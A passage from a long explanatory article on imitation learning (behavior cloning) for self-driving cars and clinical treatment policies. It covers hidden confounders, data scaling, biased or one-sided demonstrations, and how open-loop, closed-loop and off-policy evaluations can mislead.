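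A clone that uses the noisy measurement can fail at another hospital, where the equipment makes different errors. A clone that uses only the vital signs relies on how often patients with those signs have high lactate, which can also differ between hospitals. Bo and Ghassami instead aim for the action the expert would choose most often if everyone in the population had the given vital signs, whatever their lactate. This target doesn't depend on the measurement's accuracy, and it stays the same at another hospital if clinicians there follow the same rule and high lactate is equally common.

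To estimate the target they need two imperfect indicators of the hidden condition, and they use the noisy measurement and the previous vital signs. An invented example shows the calculation. Take patients whose vital signs are now the same, and split them into two equal groups by their vital signs an hour ago:

| | Lactate test reads high | Clinicians escalate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 42% | 40% |
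| Second group | 74% | 80% |
| Whole hospital population | 34% | 30% (calculated) |

The group with 32 percentage points more high readings also has 40 points more escalation, so escalation is 1.25 points higher for each additional point of high readings. The whole population's rate of high readings is 8 points below the first group's, so the estimate is 40 − 1.25 × 8 = 30%. The calculation does not use the test's error rate. With more than two levels of lactate, this step requires inverting a matrix.

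In this example, the target action is not to escalate. Clinicians escalated for 60% of the patients who actually had these vital signs, so an ordinary clone would escalate and agree with them more often than the target does. Bo and Ghassami prove that, while conditions stay the same, a clone disagrees with the expert the least of any policy with the same inputs. Their method gives up some of that agreement in exchange for stability when conditions change.

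The researchers tested the new method first on simulated data and then on hourly intensive-care records from several hospitals. The vital signs and lactate values were real, with gaps filled by interpolation. The released records contain no treatments, so the researchers simulated the clinicians' decisions with a fixed rule. They also simulated the noisy measurement. When the measurement changed between training and test, the clone that used it got much worse, while the new method stayed stable and had a lower error. However, the change reversed the relationship between the measurement and the true lactate level, which is far more drastic than the error a badly calibrated device would introduce.

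In a second test, on patients with very high lactate who had been in intensive care for at least 12 hours, the new method again had the lower error. This result is encouraging, but the theory does not explain it, because high lactate was much more common in this group than in the training data. Both tests measured agreement with the simulated clinician, so they don't show whether patients would do better.

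### Which assumptions can anyone check?

| Assumption | What data can show | Who has to judge the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The causal graph is right | Some wrong graphs conflict with the data, but no log can prove that a hidden factor is absent | Clinicians or engineers who know how decisions are made |
| The hidden factor is as common in deployment as in the old data | Nothing about the past, unless someone can reconstruct the factor from a sample of old cases | People who know how the patients or the roads have changed |
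| Noise adds to the action and fades within $k$ steps | Indirect evidence from statistical tests | Engineers, using physics where it applies |
| Earlier observations predict the current state | This can be measured directly | – |
| Past vital signs affect treatment only through current ones and the hidden condition | Little, because the condition is hidden | Clinicians |

Bo and Ghassami's method needs the last assumption, which is doubtful in practice. Clinicians watch trends, and a blood pressure of 90 worries them more if it was 120 an hour ago than if it has been 90 all day. Developers could add the trend to the current state, but they would then need another indicator to replace the past vital signs. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, warns that instrumental-variable methods often require strong assumptions that real applications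 may not satisfy.

None of these studies tested a policy on a road or in a hospital ward. Most used simulators or synthetic data, and the intensive-care experiment came closest to real practice. Even *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), which is about treatment that depends on unrecorded clinical judgment, uses a synthetic clinical task.

A simpler check is to show some clinicians only the chart, let others see the patient at the bedside, and ask both groups what they would do. If the chart-only answers match the recorded treatments much less often than the bedside answers do, the chart probably lacks something clinicians rely on. The equivalent for driving is to show people only the logged data and ask when they would brake.

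Engineers can often respond by recording more. Much of what a driver relies on is visible, so a better camera may capture the pedestrian's glance. A clinician also relies on touch, smell and conversation, which are harder to record. Hospitals can remove the confounding by running randomized trials, which assign treatment by chance. But in the invented example, even a perfect trial would show only that the drug raises average survival from 67.5% to 75%, the highest rate that any policy limited to the chart can achieve. Reaching the clinician's 87.5% requires either recording the severity or leaving the decision to the clinician.

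## What if the demonstrations are few, one-sided or wrong?

Even when a record leaves nothing out, a model can learn from it only the behavior it contains. More data can help with rare situations, and several teams have measured how much is needed. It helps much less when the record shows only successes, and not at all when every expert makes the same mistake.

### Why danger is rare in the logs of good drivers

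Competent drivers prevent most emergencies, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to handle one. A driver who slows down before a blind bend, for instance, rarely has to brake hard in it. The better the expert, the fewer such examples there are. A cloned policy drives less well than the expert, so it will get into more emergencies.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, measured how rare difficult situations are in Waymo's logs. They automatically searched 6.4 million miles for scenes such as construction zones, cars cutting in and debris on the road, and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers accepted only 30% of the results, which left 0.03%. Particular cases are far rarer. *M4World* (2026) describes a truck hauling trees that appeared in fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

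The cloning objective averages over all recorded decisions, so situations that make up 0.03% of the data get 0.03% of the weight. If a policy has the same error everywhere and that error then doubles in those situations, its average error rises by only 0.03%. The score on an open-loop test that reports the average would hardly change.

Hospital datasets are small enough to miss much more common events. With 78 patients, as in the first ECMO study, a complication that affects one patient in 100 has a 46% chance of not appearing.

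### What more hours buy

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based policy at NVIDIA on ten datasets, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their main open-loop measure was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead. They set the error at 16 hours to 1 and fitted this curve to the results:

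$$E(x) = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

Here $x$ is the number of hours. On this curve, going from 16 to 32 hours lowers the error by 11%. The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, lowered the measured error from 0.936 to 0.912 meters, or 2.6%. The researchers estimated that lowering the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Even unlimited data would lower the error only about 7% below its value at 8,192 hours.

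Part of that floor is due to the network's size, because a larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. The content of the data matters too. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%.

The closed-loop results were much worse. The researchers let the policies drive in a detailed simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far the car went before leaving the road. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometer, even with 32 times as much data. Neither altering the training images nor enlarging the planning part of the network helped. The researchers partly blame covariate shift and suggest adding demonstrations of the car returning to the middle of its lane.

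In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. Open-loop error was proportional to the number of demonstrations to the power −0.188, so each doubling cut it by about 12%. Closed-loop scores in 100 reconstructed scenes did not follow a power law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

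### Waymo's more favorable result

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, report that closed-loop driving kept improving as they increased computing power, network size and data together, using up to 447,000 hours recorded by Waymo's human safety drivers. With ten times the computing power, the best choice was a network about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The number of failures in simulation fell as a power law of computing power, toward a constant level that more computing would not remove.

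Several differences could explain why this result is better than NVIDIA's. Waymo's policy received the positions of nearby road users and the shape of the road, so it did not have to work them out from camera images. It also chose its movements from a fixed set, which the researchers suspect limits compounding error by hiding small inaccuracies. And each simulated drive lasted only 30 seconds. At 30 meters per second, a car needs 33 seconds to cover the kilometer that NVIDIA's policies typically managed, so a test of that length might have missed many of their failures.

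The two teams also measured different things. In Waymo's test, a drive failed if the policy caused a collision or if it travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had. Part of the improvement may therefore come from matching the human's pace more closely rather than from driving more safely.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* examines the internal activity of a cloned policy as its training data grows. The policy's closed-loop results approached a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to estimate where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later.

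With more data, the policy got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still did not single out the ones that mattered most. In drives that ended in a collision, the signal for the area around the car became clear only in the last second. When the researchers edited the policy's internal prediction about another vehicle, its planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, so the policy could use such information if it had it in time.

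The policy left the road more often when all other vehicles were removed, even though this should make driving easier. The researchers conclude that it relied partly on the mere presence of traffic, which most training scenes contained. With more data, it relied on traffic less. Copying alone can't explain these weaknesses, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning showed the same dependence and also detected the critical vehicle late, though it collided far less often.

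### Widening the set of routes

In a simulator, developers can choose which demonstrations to collect. Kieto wrote a program for the CARLA simulator that checked which turns the next junction allowed from the possible starting points on two town maps. The program then let the simulator's autopilot drive for 30 seconds and kept the recording only if the car made a turn the dataset still needed. This produced 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours.

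Although the program balanced the maneuvers, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a car spends most of those 30 seconds approaching or leaving the junction. The policy's error on right turns was nearly twice its error on straight roads. Kieto saw the policy drive on routes and in a town it had not trained on, but did not train comparison policies on narrower sets of routes. The experiment therefore shows how to control coverage, but not how much coverage contributed to the policy's success.

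Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding routes in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* They had a rule-based expert drive up to 8,000 additional short routes, each with one traffic scenario, across all CARLA towns. Their policy's success rate on 220 test routes rose from 55.3% to 72.7%. With the larger dataset, it also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The added routes increased both the variety and the amount of data, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

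The gain depended on the type of policy. A policy that outputs a single plan improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while a diffusion policy, which can represent several reasonable plans, improved steadily up to the largest dataset. This suggests that some reported plateaus are due to the policy as well as the data. By contrast, Codevilla and colleagues found on the NoCrash benchmark that extra hours of demonstrations from a single town often made driving worse.

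### Rare scenes or random hours?

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of increasing the share of two rare scenarios while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. For moving from a side road onto a main highway, they increased the demonstrations from 643 to 2,569, and the average error in that scenario fell by about a quarter, from 0.786 to 0.593. If this scenario followed their overall curve, achieving the same gain through random collection would require a dataset about 4.5 times as large, or 7 million more demonstrations, compared with the fewer than 2,000 they exchanged.

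Demonstrations of ordinary driving can still help a policy handle unfamiliar situations. When the same team left out all examples of steering around an obstacle at highway speed, a policy trained on 50,000 demonstrations did badly in that situation, but one trained on 2 million did about as well as it did in similar scenarios it had seen. The researchers think the larger dataset let the policy combine high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed. All these measurements were open-loop.

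Deciding which scenes to add is harder than it sounds. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, started with 1,000 ten-second clips and added 4,000 more under different rules. The score combines nine measures of safe and lawful driving, with a maximum of 100:

| How the team chose the extra clips | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra clips | 72.0 |
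| Those the policy was least certain about | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| As varied as possible | 83.6 |
| Largest predicted gain | 84.3 |

The best rule for choosing clips used small trial runs to estimate how quickly data from each city would stop being useful, then took each new clip from the city with the largest estimated remaining gain. It matched the performance of random selection with about 82% fewer clips. Choosing the clips the policy was least certain about did much worse than random selection, possibly because many of them were ambiguous and the policy learned little from them. In a second dataset, adding the clips on which the policy scored lowest worked well at first but fell behind the best rule beyond about 800 clips.

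Closed-loop evidence from rare events is limited. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model further on 10,000 random trajectories, and it then collided in 11.1% of test runs. When they added clips of rare events, the model had no collisions. It also had none when they kept only the front camera's video from those clips and generated the other views, which would let developers use ordinary dashcam footage. But the percentages match a test of only about 18 runs, so the difference would be two collisions. When they also added rare clips from another source, the model collided once.

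Current evidence suggests that well-chosen scenes are several times as useful for training as random ones, but it is much less certain that they also prevent more crashes.

### Records that contain only success

Besides containing few recoveries, a log of good driving does not show which alternatives would have ended in disaster.

Suppose a driver passes a cyclist with one meter to spare. A squared-error objective penalizes a policy that leaves two meters and one that leaves none equally, even though the first is only a little cautious and the second hits the cyclist. The log doesn't show which error is worse, because the driver made neither.

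Xu and colleagues added some of this missing information by hand. For critical moments in 479 driving segments, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. In an emergency, a path that leaves the road may deserve a high score, though an automatic scoring rule would usually penalize it. Such ratings are opinions about paths the car did not take, and they cover only the alternatives someone thought to include.

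Recoveries are easier to supply, either by shifting camera images, as ALVINN did, or by disturbing the expert. Even small disturbances might be enough. Kieto started each recording up to 25 centimeters and three degrees off course, with the sole aim of varying the routes. The policy sometimes returned to its lane after leaving the road, although the data contained no recoveries that large. Kieto suggests that the policy may have generalized from the small corrections but has not tested this.

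Unlike driving logs, medical records contain many bad outcomes, because patients deteriorate and die even when their care is good. But the records don't show the results of treatments that nobody gave. If clinicians always treat dangerously low blood pressure within minutes, the records contain no examples of what happens after an hour's delay.

### When experts disagree

A dataset usually combines experts of different skill. Suppose 80% of drivers follow the car ahead at a distance of two seconds and 20% tailgate at half a second. A policy trained to minimize squared error will follow at the average, 1.7 seconds, and one that reproduces the recorded probabilities will tailgate a fifth of the time, so both will drive worse than the careful majority.

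The average of the experts' actions can also be worse than anything they did. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it. Diffusion policies avoid this problem because they can represent both choices, but they also reproduce the bad habits in the data.

If mistakes are rare and each expert makes different ones, choosing the most common action can remove many of them, at least in states the data covers well. This does not work when the experts all make the same mistake.

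### The pulse oximeter

A *pulse oximeter* is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Its readings can be too high in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared its readings with arterial blood samples, which measure oxygen directly. When the device showed a reassuring 92% to 96% at one hospital, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

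The error affected treatment. *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) found that, among about 3,000 patients, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less extra oxygen than white patients. The gap between the device's readings and the blood samples accounted for the difference. Both studies grouped patients by recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin color.

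A cloned policy learns from those treatment decisions as its demonstrations. In this invented example, clinicians give extra oxygen whenever the device reads below 92%. Two groups of patients, equal in size, have a true oxygen level of 89%. The device reads 89% for the lighter-skinned group and 93% for the darker-skinned group, so only the lighter-skinned patients get oxygen.

| What the clone receives as input | Lighter-skinned patients treated | Darker-skinned patients treated |
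|---|---|---|
| Device reading | 100% | 0% |
| True level and skin color | 100% | 0% |
| True level only | 50% | 50% |

The clone repeats the clinicians' mistake if its input is the device reading. It does no better with the true oxygen level and the patient's skin color, because it then learns to treat the two groups differently at the same level. With only the true level, it treats both groups alike but leaves half of all these patients without the oxygen they need.

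Giving a model better inputs can't correct a wrong demonstration. Developers would have to change the recorded action, for example by asking clinicians what they would have done if they had known the patient's blood result. This is possible only for patients whose blood was sampled at about the right time.

Neither study trained a policy, but a clone would inherit the difference because its objective is to imitate the recorded behavior. The size of the effect in practice would depend on how often clinicians check the device against a blood sample.

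### Keeping only the good outcomes

An obvious repair is to train only on cases that ended well. In driving, this would mean discarding drives with a collision, and in medicine, discarding patients who died. For a given state $s$, the filtered data contains action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{good} \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(\text{good} \mid s, b)}$$

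where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the experts chose the action and $P(\text{good} \mid s, a)$ is how often the cases in which they chose it ended well. The filter favors actions followed by good outcomes, whether or not the actions caused them.

Take 200 patients with the same chart, half of them severe cases and half mild. As in the earlier example, clinicians can tell them apart, but this time the drug helps both groups, and they give it mostly to the severe cases:

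| | Patients | Survival rate | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Severe, no drug | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Mild, drug | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Mild, no drug | 90 | 80% | 72 |

Half of all the patients received the drug, but only 45 of the 119 survivors (38%) did, because healthier patients tended not to get it. A policy that copies the most common treatment among survivors would give the drug to nobody, and 50% of patients like these would survive, compared with 65% if everyone received it.

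If the chart did show severity, the filter would help. Among severe cases, the share receiving the drug would rise from 90% to 95%, and among mild cases from 10% to 11%. The filter therefore works only when the record contains whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Filtering by outcome also makes difficult situations rarer in the data. Severe cases are half of the original patients but only 32% of the survivors, so a policy trained on survivors has less data on the patients who most need good decisions. Similarly, removing drives with collisions leaves a larger share of drives on quiet roads, where speeding often has no consequences.

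### Weighting and ranking

Developers can give more weight to skilled experts instead of discarding data. Waymo's scaling study did a simple version of this by using only drives by trained safety drivers. But when skill is not known in advance, judging it by results can be misleading. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases may lose more patients than a less able colleague. Adjusting for case difficulty helps only as far as the record captures it. Weighting also doesn't correct mistakes that experts share, since even a skilled clinician who trusts a faulty oximeter will give too little oxygen.

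Ranking demonstrations can in principle produce a policy that is better than any of the experts. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learned a reward $R$ from pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. In their model, the probability that trajectory $i$ is better than trajectory $j$ is

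$$\frac{e^{R(i)}}{e^{R(i)} + e^{R(j)}}$$

If the better trajectories in a set of demonstrations make faster progress, a reward learned from that set may keep increasing at speeds beyond the fastest demonstration. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, policies trained on rewards learned this way often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The same extrapolation could be dangerous on a road, where going faster is better only up to a point.

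Learning from rankings in this way also requires a place to practice, which hospitals mostly lack. Hospitals would also need someone to decide which patients received better care. Ranking patients by survival brings back the bias toward healthier ones, and clinicians who rank the charts by hand will see the same 93% reading that misled their colleagues.

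## How can a copied policy be tested before it is trusted?

The easiest test of a cloned policy measures how closely it agrees with the expert on recordings it did not train on. Good agreement is weak evidence that the policy can act well, partly because the score averages over many moments when almost any policy would be adequate. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75% of the scenarios in the older nuScenes benchmark involve trivial straight driving.

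A planner is a policy that outputs the car's path for the next few seconds. NAVSIM tested one that keeps the current speed and heading. On ordinary driving data, it scored 79% on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort, compared with 91% for human drivers. NAVSIM then removed the scenes this planner handled well and those where the human scored badly. On the remaining scenes, the planner scored 22% and the humans 95%. Part of the planner's drop is expected, because the scenes were chosen partly by its own score. Even so, most of its original 79% came from scenes that required no real decision.

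Agreement scores also do not test the policy in the states its own errors lead to. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop scores often penalize reasonable alternatives to what the human did, and the other road users in a recording cannot respond to the policy. In one surgical experiment, lower action error coincided with more safety violations.

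### Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving with its own simulator. The open-loop score measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's over eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives in the simulator for 15 seconds. It earns points for progress, comfort and safe distances, but its score usually drops to zero if it causes a collision. All scores run from 0 to 100.

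| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small learned network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (simple rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (extended rule) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison, although its only inputs were the car's recent motion and the center line of the route, with no information about other vehicles. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead at a safe distance, drove much better than PDM-Open. In one scene, it stayed safely on the road but took a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly but drifted off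 the road as its small errors added up.

The researchers also showed that a planner's open-loop score can double without changing how the car drives. They let a network adjust PDM-Closed's path, but only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the closed-loop scores stayed at 92 and 93, while the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84. When the network could adjust the whole path, the open-loop score reached 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell to 58.

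These results don't measure compounding error alone, since a planner that cannot see other cars will hit some of them however well it copies the expert. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the simulator could also give the Intelligent Driver Model an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic follows much the same formula. This cannot be the main reason for that planner's score, though, because it did about as well when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

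### Where the two kinds of test agree

Agreement improves when the open-loop test scores the likely consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human's path. NAVSIM shows the planner one recorded moment, takes its plan for the next four seconds and works out on a simplified map where the car would go. The score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

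Each term lies between 0 and 1. NC measures whether the plan avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C how comfortable it is and EP how much progress it makes. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores 0.83, and one that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, found that a score of this type had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop results across 83 planners, while plain distance error had almost none. They then added a second stage to test recovery. Before the evaluation, they generated camera images from positions up to two meters to either side of where the human driver ended up. Each planner also had to plan from these positions, and those closest to the end of its own first plan counted most.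 Adding this stage raised the correlation to 0.89. However, the planners ranged from crude to very good, and a high correlation is easier to reach across such a range than among planners of similar quality.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Three of the 28 pairs of planners were in the opposite order. SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. The researchers attribute its lower rank to caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison reports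 slow driving separately. Repeated runs of the same planner on Bench2Drive can also differ by about five points.

Small improvements are harder to predict. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of one planner from different points in its training. Versions with better open-loop progress scores tended to drive better in closed-loop tests, but those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse. The researchers suspect this is because the recorded traffic could not react. More encouragingly, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as they scaled up one family of planners.

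Open-loop tests can still identify a very weak policy. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the planner with the largest distance error drove worst in closed loop, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best. A low distance error therefore can't show that a policy is ready for the road.

### From replayed traffic to real roads

Developers can test a driving policy in increasingly realistic settings, each of which leaves something out.

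| Test | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop with replayed traffic | The policy lives with its own errors | Other drivers' reactions |
| Simulation with reactive traffic | Other cars respond | Unusual or irrational responses |
| Learned world model | Realistic sensor data for rare events | Errors in what the model invents |
| Closed course | A real car, sensors and road surface | Anything the engineers did not stage |
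| Road driving with a safety driver | Real traffic | What would have happened without a takeover |
| Driverless operation | The real outcome | Events too rare to have occurred yet |

Replayed cars follow their recorded paths even if the policy's car is in the way. Dauner and colleagues call the resulting traffic excessively aggressive. But their reactive cars keep strictly to the center of the lane and behave too passively. The human's recorded drive scored 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with reactive traffic, though the path was the same. A policy that scores 80 in such a simulator might therefore be a mediocre driver, or a good one in unrealistic traffic.

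Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators, including CARLA, typically rely on replayed movements or simple rules. This is dangerous. Suppose that simulated drivers always brake when a car cuts in, but 2% of real drivers do not, and a collision follows. A policy that cuts in once every ten drives would average two collisions per 1,000 drives on the road but none in the simulator, no matter how many drives were simulated.

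World models are neural networks that generate what the car's sensors would record as the policy drives. Waymo built one on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, and uses it to create events such as a tornado or a vehicle driving the wrong way. It can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene produce broken images if the car strays too far from the original route. The world model fills in the missing views, but no recording exists to check them against. Waymo's announcement of the model contains no error figures, and the company acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations.

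On a closed course, the physics and sensors are real, but engineers choose the hazards. On public roads, a safety driver takes over before many potential crashes, so engineers must estimate what the policy would have done next, usually in a simulator. Driverless operation removes this uncertainty, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles.

### Testing a treatment policy on old records

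For most treatments, no simulator predicts a patient's response well enough to stand in for the patient. Researchers therefore use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one policy would perform from data collected under another. Its basic method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment the new policy would have been more likely to choose.

Let $\pi_b$ be the clinicians' policy and $\pi_e$ the policy under evaluation. Under any policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

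$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,p(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$$

The factors $p(s_1)$ and $p(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$ describe the patients and how their bodies respond. Nobody knows them, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_b(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

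Let $G(\tau)$ be the outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The average outcome under the new policy is then

$$\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i)$$

The last expression uses only recorded patients. It requires that clinicians sometimes chose each action the new policy would choose, because the records contain no outcomes for a treatment nobody gave.

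### How 10,000 patients become 115

Suppose the new policy always picks one definite action, and clinicians pick the same action 80% of the time. Over 20 decisions, the chance that a patient's whole treatment matches the policy is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. Of 10,000 patients, roughly 115 match. Each of them has a weight of about 87, and the other 9,885 have zero weight.

The estimate therefore depends on very few people. If the true survival rate under the policy is 80%, the formula above has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and it can produce survival rates above 100%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ prevents impossible values and reduces the margin to about 7 points, but adds a small bias. In this example, the new estimate is the survival rate of the 115 matching patients.

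| Clinicians' agreement with the policy, per decision | Matching patients out of 10,000 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,179 | 0.9 points |
| 95% | 3,585 | 1.3 points |
| 90% | 1,216 | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 115 | 7.3 points |

Long treatments make matches much rarer. The first ECMO study had 78 children and about 215 hourly decisions for each. Even if clinicians agreed with a policy on 99% of those decisions, only about nine children would match it throughout. At 80% agreement, there would be practically no chance of a single match. The method therefore works best for policies that barely change current care, which have the least potential to improve it.

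### When the records point the wrong way

The weights are correct only if the chart contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the earlier example of severe and mild patients with identical charts, clinicians gave a drug only to the severe half. With unlimited data and a single decision, importance weighting gives these results:

| Policy | Survival estimated from the records | True survival |
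|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 95% | 67.5% |
| Copy the recorded frequencies | 87.5% | 71.25% |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 75% |

The estimated ranking is exactly backward because the method assumes that severe cases would do as well without the drug as mild cases did.

The method in the middle row can fail when the policy being tested is a clone. Clinicians' action probabilities are not in the records, so researchers usually estimate them by fitting a model to the clinicians' choices, which is behavior cloning. If they then evaluate the same model as a treatment policy, every weight is exactly 1, and the estimate equals the clinicians' own survival rate, however badly the clone would treat patients.

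### Guidance and later improvements

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, pose three questions about such studies. Did the policy have access to all the variables that influenced the clinicians' decisions? How large was the dataset really? Will the policy behave as intended with future patients? The second question calls for the *effective sample size*, for which a common formula is

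$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This gives 115 in the example with 10,000 patients. To answer the third question, clinicians need to look at the policy's recommendations, because a mistake in the reward or data processing can give dangerous advice a high estimated value. Off-policy estimates were also part of a dispute over a policy for treating sepsis.

Later work mostly tries to reduce the variance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extended *doubly robust* methods to sequences of decisions. These methods predict each patient's outcome with a model, then use the weights only to correct the model's errors. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the unstable weights affect the estimate less. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares how often two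 policies reach each state, which avoids multiplying ratios over the whole treatment. This works only if the recorded state summarizes everything relevant in the patient's history. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) adds experts' judgments of what would have happened under treatments that patients did not receive.

None of these methods can recover a cause that is missing from the data. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) calculate how wrong an estimate could be if hidden factors had a limited influence on decisions. When such factors can affect every decision, even a small influence on each one can heavily bias the estimate. Useful limits on the error are easier to obtain when hidden factors affect only one decision.

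### Shadow deployment and trials

In a *shadow deployment*, the policy receives live patient data and records its advice without showing it to clinicians. Researchers later compare the advice with what the clinicians did. This shows whether the software handles late laboratory results and missing values, and how often it disagrees with current care. Reviewers can examine the disagreements for dangerous doses or signs that the policy relies on the wrong cue, such as advice that changes only after a clinician has ordered a test.

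A shadow run is also a good way to check a policy at a new hospital. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes diagnostic systems that lost accuracy when the scanner, hospital or patient mix changed. But the test is still open-loop, so if the policy recommends less fluid than a patient received, the run cannot show whether less fluid would have been better.

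A randomized trial can test a copied medical policy by randomly choosing which patients' clinicians receive its advice, so that hidden differences between the groups tend to balance out. Clinicians who see advice for one patient may start treating their other patients differently, so researchers may prefer to randomize whole wards or hospitals. If clinicians can reject the advice, the trial measures the effect of offering it, not how the policy would perform alone.

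A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, and more if whole wards are randomized. Even a trial this large may miss rare harms. If none of 6,000 patients suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000.

### The standard of safety engineering

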